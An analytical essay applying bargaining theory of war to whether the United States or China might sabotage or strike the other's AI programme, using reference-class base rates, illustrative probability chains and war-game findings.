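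Lake also doubted that private information was much of an obstacle. In his account, leaders on both sides deceived themselves and ignored what they could have learned. He added that bargaining theory leaves out the burden of governing a defeated country and the influence of domestic interest groups. He concluded that scholars needed a new theory of war based on how people actually form beliefs.

These objections have different implications for how many wars we should expect. Self-deception and a fixed belief that the enemy is evil can cause wars that the rational model doesn't predict. The cost of occupation should make wars rarer, but only if leaders consider it beforehand. Lake therefore gives good reasons to doubt the model's account of Iraq but doesn't explain why so many other declining states stayed at peace.

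Lake also objected that problems of information and commitment exist everywhere, so they can't explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea. Debs and Monteiro answered that the problems vary in severity, and that their model uses this variation to predict war. Their argument is stronger than Lake's on this point. But they conceded that a rational model can't explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would shift power so much. This is a large concession, because the perceived size of the shift largely determines whether the model predicts war.

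Lake did not give up on bargaining theory. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) write that the view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced the older view of war as a pursuit of victory, even in widely used textbooks.

### Why one case can't settle the matter

Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that there is a limit to how well anyone can predict wars caused by private information. Governments have already adjusted their offers to everything they know about each other, so whether a crisis ends in war depends on mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. Researchers can identify pairs of states that are very unlikely to fight, but he thought their best predictions about the rest would be little better than chance.

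He illustrated this with two states dividing $100, each with an even chance of winning a fight. A fight would cost A $20, and A knows only that it would cost B between nothing and $50. In Gartzke's solution, A demands $75, which suits the average opponent, and half of its possible opponents fight. This overstates the danger of war, because A also loses money in a fight. A would do better to demand $65, and then only 30 percent of opponents would fight. But A still couldn't tell in advance whether its opponent would fight.

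A single peaceful crisis, or even several, can't refute this kind of theory, because such a theory allows for peace in any crisis and predicts only how often war should occur. Testing it requires a representative sample of crises, including those that didn't lead to war.

Gartzke exempted commitment problems from this argument. In the basic model of preventive war, both sides have complete information, and the same inputs always give the same outcome. This makes the model easier to refute in principle, but nobody can observe what odds a leader expected to face ten years later.

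The theory is even harder to test because war has other possible causes. Jackson and Morelli cite Jonathan Kirshner's work from 2000 for the idea that bargaining can fail because the prize is indivisible. A historian can usually find private information, a commitment problem or an indivisible prize behind a war. Each may be a good explanation, but if scholars can choose among them after the war has started, it isn't clear what outcome would count against the theory as a whole.

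### Why a preventive war is hard to stop

Gartzke separately objected to the commitment problem on the grounds that if two states are fighting because one of them will grow stronger, they need some reason to stop. A settlement that leaves the power shift in place doesn't remove the reason for the war. If another settlement would remove it, fully informed states could have agreed to it before fighting and avoided the losses. He concluded that a true preventive war must continue until one side can't keep fighting. States would foresee such a terrible war and avoid it in all but extreme situations, so preventive wars should be intense and relatively rare.

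This is probably too strong, because war can achieve some things that an agreement can't. Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981 without either country fighting to exhaustion. Chadefaux's model implies that Iraq could have dismantled the reactor itself in return for something, but Israel would then have had to trust it not to build another in secret. Even a full-scale war doesn't have to end in collapse, and Japan's war with Russia ended in a negotiated peace after about a year and a half.

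Even so, the evidence on how wars end gives Gartzke some support. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) combines statistics on two centuries of wars between states with nine case studies. Most of these wars were short and did limited damage, while a few long and intense ones caused a disproportionate share of deaths. Weisiger found that wars rooted in commitment problems were unusually long and severe.

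Weisiger compared the commitment-problem explanation with two others. If two states fight because they disagree about who is stronger, they gradually learn the answer from the battles and can settle. If a leader fights for private gain, the fighting also reveals information that eventually makes a settlement possible. Fighting over a commitment problem doesn't lead to a settlement in this way, because neither side learns anything that would make the other's promises more reliable.

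His finding is better evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of how often it leads to war, because all of his cases are wars and can't show how many similar power shifts passed peacefully. *Logics of War* also distinguishes commitment problems caused by shifting power from those caused by a belief that the enemy is aggressive by nature. The second kind can keep a war going even if neither side is declining, so a long and terrible war is not necessarily a preventive one.

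### Could rarity confirm the model?

Defenders of the model can reply that it predicts war only when a large shift in power happens quickly, and that such shifts are rare. If so, a record with few preventive wars is what the model predicts.

Ordinary economic growth seldom produces a jump in power large enough for the model to predict war. Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power, and the leading state has 60 percent. A rival whose power grows five percentage points a year faster than the leader's gains about one point in the first year and 12 points in ten years. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the jump must exceed 25 points in a single period. Even the worked example based on Fearon's version required a jump of about seven points.

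The strength of this argument depends on how long a period lasts. Growth at this pace is far too slow to cause a war in either version if states can renegotiate every year, but it is fast enough in Fearon's version if they must keep a deal for ten years. The model doesn't specify the length, so a defender who chooses it after seeing the outcome can explain either war or peace. Researchers should choose the length beforehand, for example by checking how often the two states actually revised their agreements.

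The total number of preventive wars can't show whether the model is wrong or its conditions seldom hold, because both would produce few wars. The useful comparison is between cases that meet the conditions and cases that don't. Researchers would have to choose the cases without looking at the outcome, and look for records showing that the leaders of the declining state:

- expected the rival's power to jump too far and too fast for its concessions to make up for the loss;
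- thought they could win now at an acceptable cost;
- saw no agreement that would limit the rival's growth and that they could verify;
- did not expect the war to hurt them personally much more than it hurt their country.

The rarity of preventive war would support the model if few leaders ever met all four conditions and those who did usually went to war. If those leaders went to war no more often than other declining leaders, the model would be wrong about what causes these wars, even if its algebra is correct.

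Five well-documented qualifying cases that stayed peaceful could be strong evidence against the model. Suppose that, after allowing for mistakes in reading the records, the model implies at least an even chance of war in each qualifying case. The probability of five peaceful cases in a row would then be no more than about 3 percent. If the true rate of war were only one in ten, that probability would be 59 percent.

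The best-known cases of restraint don't clearly meet all four conditions. American planners in 1949 doubted that they could win, Soviet leaders in 1969 feared a long ground war, and the United States reached an agreement with North Korea in 1994. Germany in 1914 comes closer to meeting all four, and it went to war. This pattern is only weak evidence that the conditions seldom hold. Historians know these cases well partly because of how they ended, and anyone who knows that a crisis ended peacefully can usually find a missing condition.

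Bell and Johnson's forecasts of national power could help researchers identify sudden shifts without considering whether war followed. The other three conditions depend on what leaders believed, so to assess them researchers would need the archives of governments that stayed at peace as well as those that attacked.

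## Would a state falling behind in AI attack the leader?

In the bargaining model, a state attacks a rising rival if the rival's power is about to jump, attacking now would leave the state better off, and no deal can limit the jump. Forecasts about AI disagree mainly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, would create those conditions. Most of these forecasts are about the United States and China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced American models are months ahead of China's.

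### Why some forecasters expect sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear power, whereas under MAIM a state would hold back because its rivals would wreck its project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his coauthors find this threat believable because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

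*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum version of the same argument, gives two reasons why rivals might act against a state building a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly everything. The state could threaten its rivals' survival if it controlled the superintelligence, and it would endanger everyone, including itself, if it lost control.

Fear of an accident is not a preventive motive in Levy's sense, because a state could have it even if the leader were an ally. It also leaves more room for a deal. The leader doesn't want to lose control either, so growing stronger wouldn't give it a reason to break a promise to be careful. But the leader may be much more confident than its rivals that it can keep control, and they may have no way to check.

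MAIM is hard to test because years of peace would fit its forecast about as well as a series of attacks would. If the threat of sabotage works, governments give up their bids for dominance and no attack occurs, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of arming.

The usual argument for racing to superintelligence also implies a risk of attack, because it assumes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over every other superpower's armed forces. If Chinese leaders believe this too, they should see an American victory as a threat to their state's survival, and they have a reason to attack unless they think they can still win. By this logic, a close race is safer than a lopsided one, at least until one side pulls away. But the argument shows only what supporters of racing should expect. Governments may not share their assumptions, and even a government that does may see no attack that would work.

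*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down.

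These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The comparison is weaker if AGI really is decisive, because a well-protected AI project might then let its owner dominate others, whereas missiles hidden in submarines only protected theirs. A rival that believed this could find the protection itself alarming. If AGI isn't decisive, resilience looks like a much better policy.

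### Why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely

Burdette and Demelash's forecast rests on four variables, which Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an AI newsletter, quotes from a later version of their paper published by RAND:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including a future in which the rival makes excessive demands without fighting.

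The list is close to Levy's four expectations. It mainly adds the choice among strategies, since a government that fears a rival's AGI can compare war with sabotage or sanctions. The risk of war rises if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and rises further if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. They must also believe that force would work without setting off a general war. A government could easily hold one or two of these beliefs, but it would probably need nearly all of them to attack.

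*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, compares three scenarios and finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker would then be the AI leader, which is the declining state in bargaining theory because it would expect its advantage to shrink once its rival caught up. The United States was in this position with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949.

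A monopolist would probably be more tempted to attack than a state falling behind. It would know what AGI can do, while a state worried about a rival's future AGI has only forecasts. It might also be able to use AGI in the attack. And the states that attacked Iraq and Iran were far stronger than their targets. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without a war, so even an attack by a monopolist may be quite unlikely.

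It matters a great deal which state is behind. China would be attacking a country with stronger armed forces and a larger nuclear arsenal. If the United States fell behind, it would still have the world's strongest military but would fear a deep decline, which is close to the combination Copeland considers most dangerous.

### Planning for a Chinese lead

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers this second possibility in his CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The report recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that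 the measures Stokes wants the government to prepare for go as far as strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking data centres because of how China might one day use them would be extremely reckless.

Stokes was asking for preparation, and a think tank's report isn't government policy. American officials also studied attacks on the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean nuclear programmes but never carried them out. The report is better evidence that people close to government can imagine such an attack than that one is coming. It also calls for talks with China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more discussion.

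China would also have to take the lead first. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital had left Chinese labs short of computing power. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan thought the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power were all that mattered. Other factors matter too, which is why Stokes worries about a surprise breakthrough.

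### How AI compares with earlier power shifts

The table compares AI with earlier shifts in power on seven points that affected whether states fought. The last column shows how each point changes the risk that the state falling behind will start a war, all else equal.

| | Earlier power shifts | AI | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually slow, except for new weapons | Possibly very fast | Higher |
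| Visibility | Armies, railways and nuclear tests were fairly easy to see | Buildings are visible, capabilities much less so | Somewhat higher |
| Belief in the trend | German leaders in 1914 were sure that Russia was rising | China's leaders seem less convinced than America's that AGI is decisive | Lower for now |
| Feasibility of a strike | Good against one reactor, poor against a great power | Good against one site, poor against a whole industry | Lower |
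| Nuclear retaliation | Impossible before 1945 | Possible for both countries | Much lower |
| Cheaper substitutes | Embargoes, alliances, sabotage | Espionage, copying, sabotage | Lower |
| Ownership | Governments controlled most military power | Companies build the leading systems | Probably higher |

### Speed and visibility

According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), an account of a paper on AI and power, a country that is behind loses more from a conflict than from lagging somewhat if AI's benefits are gradual. If the benefits are abrupt and decisive, it has to strike before its chance passes or accept permanent inferiority. This second case is equivalent to Powell's condition, which ordinary economic growth almost never meets. AI might meet it, because AI systems already help to build their successors. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse,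 who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling up without a collective agreement to slow down.

Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might sometimes fail. New weapons need factories, and armies need time to learn how to use them. If this takes years, the rival can respond and the two sides can keep revising their bargain. AI looks more dangerous than economic growth on this point, but whether it is as dangerous as a first nuclear weapon depends on how quickly a state can put it to military use.

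Foreign governments will also have trouble measuring the shift. During the missile gap, American analysts at least knew what they were looking for. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a war. Other countries can tell when a nuclear test has happened, but CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor an observable one.

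This does not clearly make war more likely. Without a clear deadline, leaders can always put off the decision, which helped keep the peace in many earlier declines. But in Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that can't see what its rival is building may attack without proof. Good spying would reduce that danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will be able to follow technical work inside American projects because American security is too weak to prevent it.

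In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI, when governments misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Bargaining theory supports Kreps on openness but not on speed, because a shorter period of confusion helps little if it ends in a jump in power too large for any concession to offset.

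### What Washington and Beijing believe

German leaders in 1914 expected Russia to be too strong by about 1917, but there is no agreed date for AGI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that the estimated dates have since become much earlier. Many people now expect AGI within ten years, and a few think it is already here.

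American politicians often talk as if AGI would decide everything. Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such statements may exaggerate what officials believe in private, because they also help to raise money and fend off regulation.

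Stokes, however, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. IAPS adds that doubt that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. The US government sounds the most convinced, but it is already ahead. China's government has more reason to be afraid, yet it seems less worried. Apart from nuclear weapons, this relative lack of worry is probably the main reason to expect no Chinese attack soon.

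Chinese leaders' view of superintelligence could change quickly. The research on Germany's view of Russia suggests that leaders can keep an old estimate for years and then revise it all at once. If Chinese leaders came to believe in superintelligence only when the United States was close to building it, they would recognize the danger with little time left to act. American talk of winning could also change their minds. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since explaining how powerful AI may become could give leaders a reason to attack. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish repost of a RAND abstract, describes a race in which both governments regard defeat as a dire threat.

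### Could an attack work?

Large data centres are fixed and obvious targets, and some American ones now draw about a gigawatt of power. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that at least one government considers data centres worth bombing, but Iran was already at war with the United States, so they don't show that a state would start a war over AI.

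Destroying a building is much easier than stopping a national AI programme. The leader would still have its researchers, its other sites and any copies of its models, much as Iraq kept its scientists after Israel bombed Osirak. An attack would mostly delay the leader, possibly not by enough for the attacker to overtake it. If the leader is eight months ahead and an attack sets it back by six, it is still two months ahead. If it then retaliates and sets the attacker back by four months, its lead grows to six. With the same retaliation, the attacker would have to delay the leader by more than 12 months to take the lead.

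A one-month lead would be far easier to overturn, but the state behind could then reasonably hope to catch up without attacking. The case for attacking is strongest if the lead is too long to close peacefully but short enough to close by force, which may be a narrow range. An attack that only delayed the leader could also be worthwhile if it gave the state behind time, for example to negotiate or improve its defences. Burdette and Demelash suggest reducing an attacker's chances further by spreading AGI development across hardened, redundant data centres.

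The risk of nuclear retaliation reduces the risk of open war more than any other factor in the comparison. No state attacked over its nuclear programme could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China and the United States both could. Fearon doubts that AGI would let either country escape that danger. Two researchers interviewed by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez largely agree, though they accept that very fast progress could create dangerous periods before the rival adapts. Nuclear weapons do much less to deter sabotage, since few leaders would risk their cities over a damaged computer system.

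### Espionage, copying and private companies

A state that is behind can try to steal what the leader has built. Soviet spies did this during the Manhattan Project, which helped their country build its own bomb sooner. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on AI strategy reproduced by Kritik Bakis, suggests that even a partial Chinese investment would make China more likely to follow closely behind the United States or unexpectedly catch up. If so, China could let American companies pay for expensive mistakes and then copy what works. That would be far better than war, unless a lead of a few months turned out to be permanent.

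American export controls on advanced chips limit China's growth in AI without draining its existing military strength, so they are less dangerous than the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. But they also make catching up harder. If the controls ever convinced Chinese leaders that catching up was hopeless, those leaders would lose one of the best reasons not to attack.

Sabotage is another substitute for war, and Stokes thinks a cyberattack on AGI systems might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But it may not achieve much. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to try. It adds that even AGI would have no reliable way into systems cut off from outside networks. Stuxnet did get into such a system at Natanz, however, so a state falling behind could expect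 sabotage to work sometimes and for a while. That makes sabotage considerably more likely than war, though repeated attempts could still lead to war.

The power shifts that frightened earlier governments rarely involved privately owned technology. The states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty owned the battleships they agreed to scrap, but private companies build the leading American AI systems. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* argues that these companies understand the technology better than their regulators do. It also finds that the balance of power between the companies and the state is unsettled, citing the falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026. A president who promised China that American labs would slow down might have trouble making them do it. A sudden breakthrough could also surprise the leader's own government, leaving it no time to reassure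 other states.

Companies can also lower the risk of an attack. They want foreign customers, and a country that can buy or copy much of a rival's AI has less to gain from bombing it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think companies could help make a deal possible. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Firms might join because membership could open profitable markets. But the standards would reassure a rival only if it believed that the leader had no unmarked systems elsewhere.

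## What odds does history give for an attack on a leading AI programme?

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. No state has openly attacked a great power's AI programme to stop it from pulling ahead. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that a proposal to consider bombing Chinese data centres has led to no actual incident. The cases therefore have to come from rivalries over other kinds of power, and the estimate depends largely on which cases are chosen.

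### Five possible reference classes

| Reference class | What counts as an event | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading power overtaking another, 1860–1975 | War between the two within about 20 years | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Great powers that fell in rank since 1870 | War around the time of the fall | 1–4 of 18 | 6–22% |
| Nuclear programmes that rivals attacked or seriously considered attacking, to 2000 | Any attack on the programme | 3 of 9 | 33% |
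| Suspected nuclear programmes since 1998 | Bombing or invasion | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Nuclear-armed great powers with a worried rival | Attack on the homeland to halt its growth | 0 of perhaps 20 | Below about 14% |

The overtakings Organski and Kugler studied involve rivals of similar strength, as an AI race between the United States and China would. But their 50 percent rate includes wars that either side started for any reason, all before nuclear weapons existed, so it is a poor guide to whether a state falling behind would attack today.

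MacDonald and Parent at least studied declining states, though the other side may have started some of the wars they counted. Most of these states also declined slowly and had years to adjust, while a state facing a rival's AGI might not have that long.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest match to an attack on an AI programme in motive, because the attacker wants to stop a technology, but they are a poor match in risk, because none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The rate up to 2000 also leaves out every programme that nobody considered attacking. Of the nine programmes, only Iraq's was attacked by a state that was not already fighting Iraq, so the rate for peacetime attacks is one in nine, or 11 percent.

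The nuclear-armed great powers are the best match for a strike or war between the United States and China because they could have retaliated. Ukraine has struck targets deep inside Russia, but it was resisting an invasion, not trying to stop Russia from growing stronger.

### What zero attacks can show

Since 1949 the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union or China, and the Soviet Union could have attacked China, to hold back a rival that already had nuclear weapons. A researcher who divides these rivalries into periods of several years might count 20 opportunities and no attacks.

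That doesn't mean the chance of an attack is zero. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of an event at the next opportunity as

(s + 1) / (n + 2),

where s is the number of events so far and n the number of opportunities. With none in 20, the answer is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. The rule assumes that, before seeing the record, every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. This is generous to the possibility of attack, since with no record at all the rule gives 50 percent. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on very low and very high rates and gives 2.4 percent.

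We can also calculate how high the true rate could be without making the record surprising. If the rate were 14 percent, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no attacks in 20 opportunities. Statisticians call that 14 percent the 95 percent upper limit.

Both results treat the 20 opportunities as separate tests, although the same two states faced each other from one period to the next, often with the same leaders and much the same weapons. If the 20 periods contain only as much information as five independent cases, Laplace's rule gives 14 percent and the upper limit rises to 45 percent. These figures are higher because a smaller record moves the estimate less far from its starting point of 50 percent, so they aren't evidence of greater danger.

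A rate per opportunity is also easy to mistake for a rate per year. If each opportunity lasted five years, 4.5 percent per opportunity would be about 0.9 percent a year. Treating the 4.5 percent as a yearly rate would give a 37 percent chance of attack within a decade, instead of about 9 percent. The same mistake is possible with the nuclear programmes, where Iran counts as one case although the United States and Israel had more than 20 years in which to bomb its programme before they did.

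A forecaster can combine reference classes by weighting them. Giving 80 percent of the weight to the nuclear-armed great powers, at 4.5 percent, and 20 percent to the suspected programmes since 1998 produces a forecast of 16 percent. Reversing the weights produces 49 percent. The forecasts differ only because of the weights, which depend on whether a leading AI power is more like the Soviet Union or Iraq, and on the question of open attack it is much more like the Soviet Union.

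### An illustrative chain

Another method is to break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. The figures below are invented. They concern a single race in which one country gets close to AGI, and each percentage assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| | Covert sabotage | Limited strike | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's leaders believe the shift would be decisive | 50% | 50% | 50% |
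| They see it coming in time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The attack looks feasible | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| They choose it over the alternatives | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| **Chance of this attack** | **13%** | **0.9%** | **0.15%** |

A forecast of "an attack" means little unless it specifies the kind of attack. With these figures, sabotage is about 14 times as likely as a limited strike and 84 times as likely as a deliberate war. History supports this ranking but can't confirm the ratios, because successful sabotage may never become public.

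Halving the value of any step in a chain like this halves the result, so the step with the most uncertain value matters most. The next table shows the effect of changing one step at a time for the limited strike.

| Step | Plausible range | Resulting chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the shift is decisive | 20–80% | 0.4–1.4% |
| Seeing it in time | 40–80% | 0.6–1.2% |
| Feasibility | 10–60% | 0.3–1.8% |
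| Choice over alternatives | 2–40% | 0.2–3.6% |

The estimate depends most on how likely a government is to choose a strike over the alternatives. History does little to narrow the range for this step, because no government has yet had to choose between bombing, stealing from and negotiating with a nuclear-armed rival that it believed was about to gain a decisive technology. The chance of a strike ranges from about one in 6,000, with every step at its lowest value, to 15 percent, with every step at its highest.

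The feasibility estimate could also be too high. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The 10 percent in the last step has to describe leaders who are already convinced they will be dominated within a year or two. They would accept more risk than today's leaders, who mostly don't expect this. Basing the estimate on today's leaders would count their doubts twice, because the first step already includes them.

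### Attacks by another route

The chain also leaves out wars that escalate from sabotage or limited strikes. Suppose one in 50 acts of sabotage and one in four limited strikes lead to war. The chance of war by escalation would then be about 0.5 percent, three times the chance of a war the rival chose from the start. These figures are invented too, but the risk is real. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Jacob Stokes calls strikes on Chinese data centres the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

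A war over something else could also lead to strikes on AI facilities. Most attacks on nuclear programmes came about this way, as did Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres, which *Data Center Warfare* (Kollars, 2026) describes as retaliation. IAPS adds that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. If the chance of such a war were 10 percent, and one in five such wars included a strike on data centres, this route would add 2 percentage points to the chance of an attack, more than twice the chain's figure for a limited strike. But such a strike might have little to do with fear of decline.

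### Published forecasts

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, has published a three-step estimate of the chance that China attacks American AI and the United States backs down. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it attacks and delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent.

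That figure is for sabotage succeeding as a restraint on the United States. The chance of the attacks themselves comes from the first two steps alone, and is 42 percent. This is far above the 13 percent for sabotage in the invented chain, partly because Delaney counts attacks of any severity. In rising order, they are:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring criminals to cut cables;
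- frequent assassinations of leading researchers;
- conventional missile strikes;
- tactical nuclear strikes;
- nuclear explosions high above the country that destroy electronics over a wide area.

Delaney thinks the items at the top of the list are much more likely than those at the bottom, so cyberattacks and covert sabotage probably account for most of the 42 percent. The forecast is one analyst's judgement and has no end date.

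Even people who follow the subject closely disagree about the first step. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it impose its will on every other state. A reader who had spent time on the question put the chance below 10 percent, for reasons much like Fearon's. If Chinese leaders were only 10 percent likely to expect disempowerment, the 42 percent would fall to 6 percent. But leaders' beliefs may not match the true odds.

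The definition of an attack can change a forecast just as much. According to one reply to Wildeford and Delaney, stealing a leader's model is arguably a form of sabotage, since it shrinks the leader's advantage. On that definition an attack is close to certain, because states routinely spy on each other's technology.

Burdette and Demelash judge that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, which could mean a probability anywhere from a fraction of 1 percent to 10 percent or more. Their judgement is therefore compatible with most of the estimates for war above and hard to check against events.

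Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first makes the rivalry less stable, while adding shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, can make cooperation possible. These results follow from assumed payoffs, and the paper gives no probability that real governments have them.

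### War games

The largest set of war games on the subject is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build AI that would transform society. A session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. For the paper, an outside specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about patterns they had noticed.

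The facilitators recalled "quite a few games" in which the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attack often came late in the game, and their example was a Chinese cyber operation to halt an American company's research or steal its results. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Over the years, the facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They thought players felt justified in attacking when no treaty guaranteed the losing side's independence, which is another example of the commitment problem. But in the few games with an agreement to slow down or build the technology together, players often broke it.

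"Quite a few" could mean five games or 25, so it doesn't provide a rate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are more precise about Taiwan, reporting that in around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade the island and seize its chip factories. This is still a rate among players, who know that the game will end soon and that they won't have to live in the country they take to war. Players also know from the rules that the technology will be transformative, which settles much of the first step in the chain before anyone makes a decision.

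RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an American president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. This supports the view that belief in a lasting advantage leads people to favour aggression, but people who already favoured a hard line may also have been quicker to believe in such an advantage.

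Random assignment could separate the two explanations. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used random assignment in crisis games in early 2023, in which players were unsure how far a rival had adopted AI. In a similar trial, researchers could tell some players that AGI gives a lasting lead and others that it doesn't, then compare how many in each group choose to attack.
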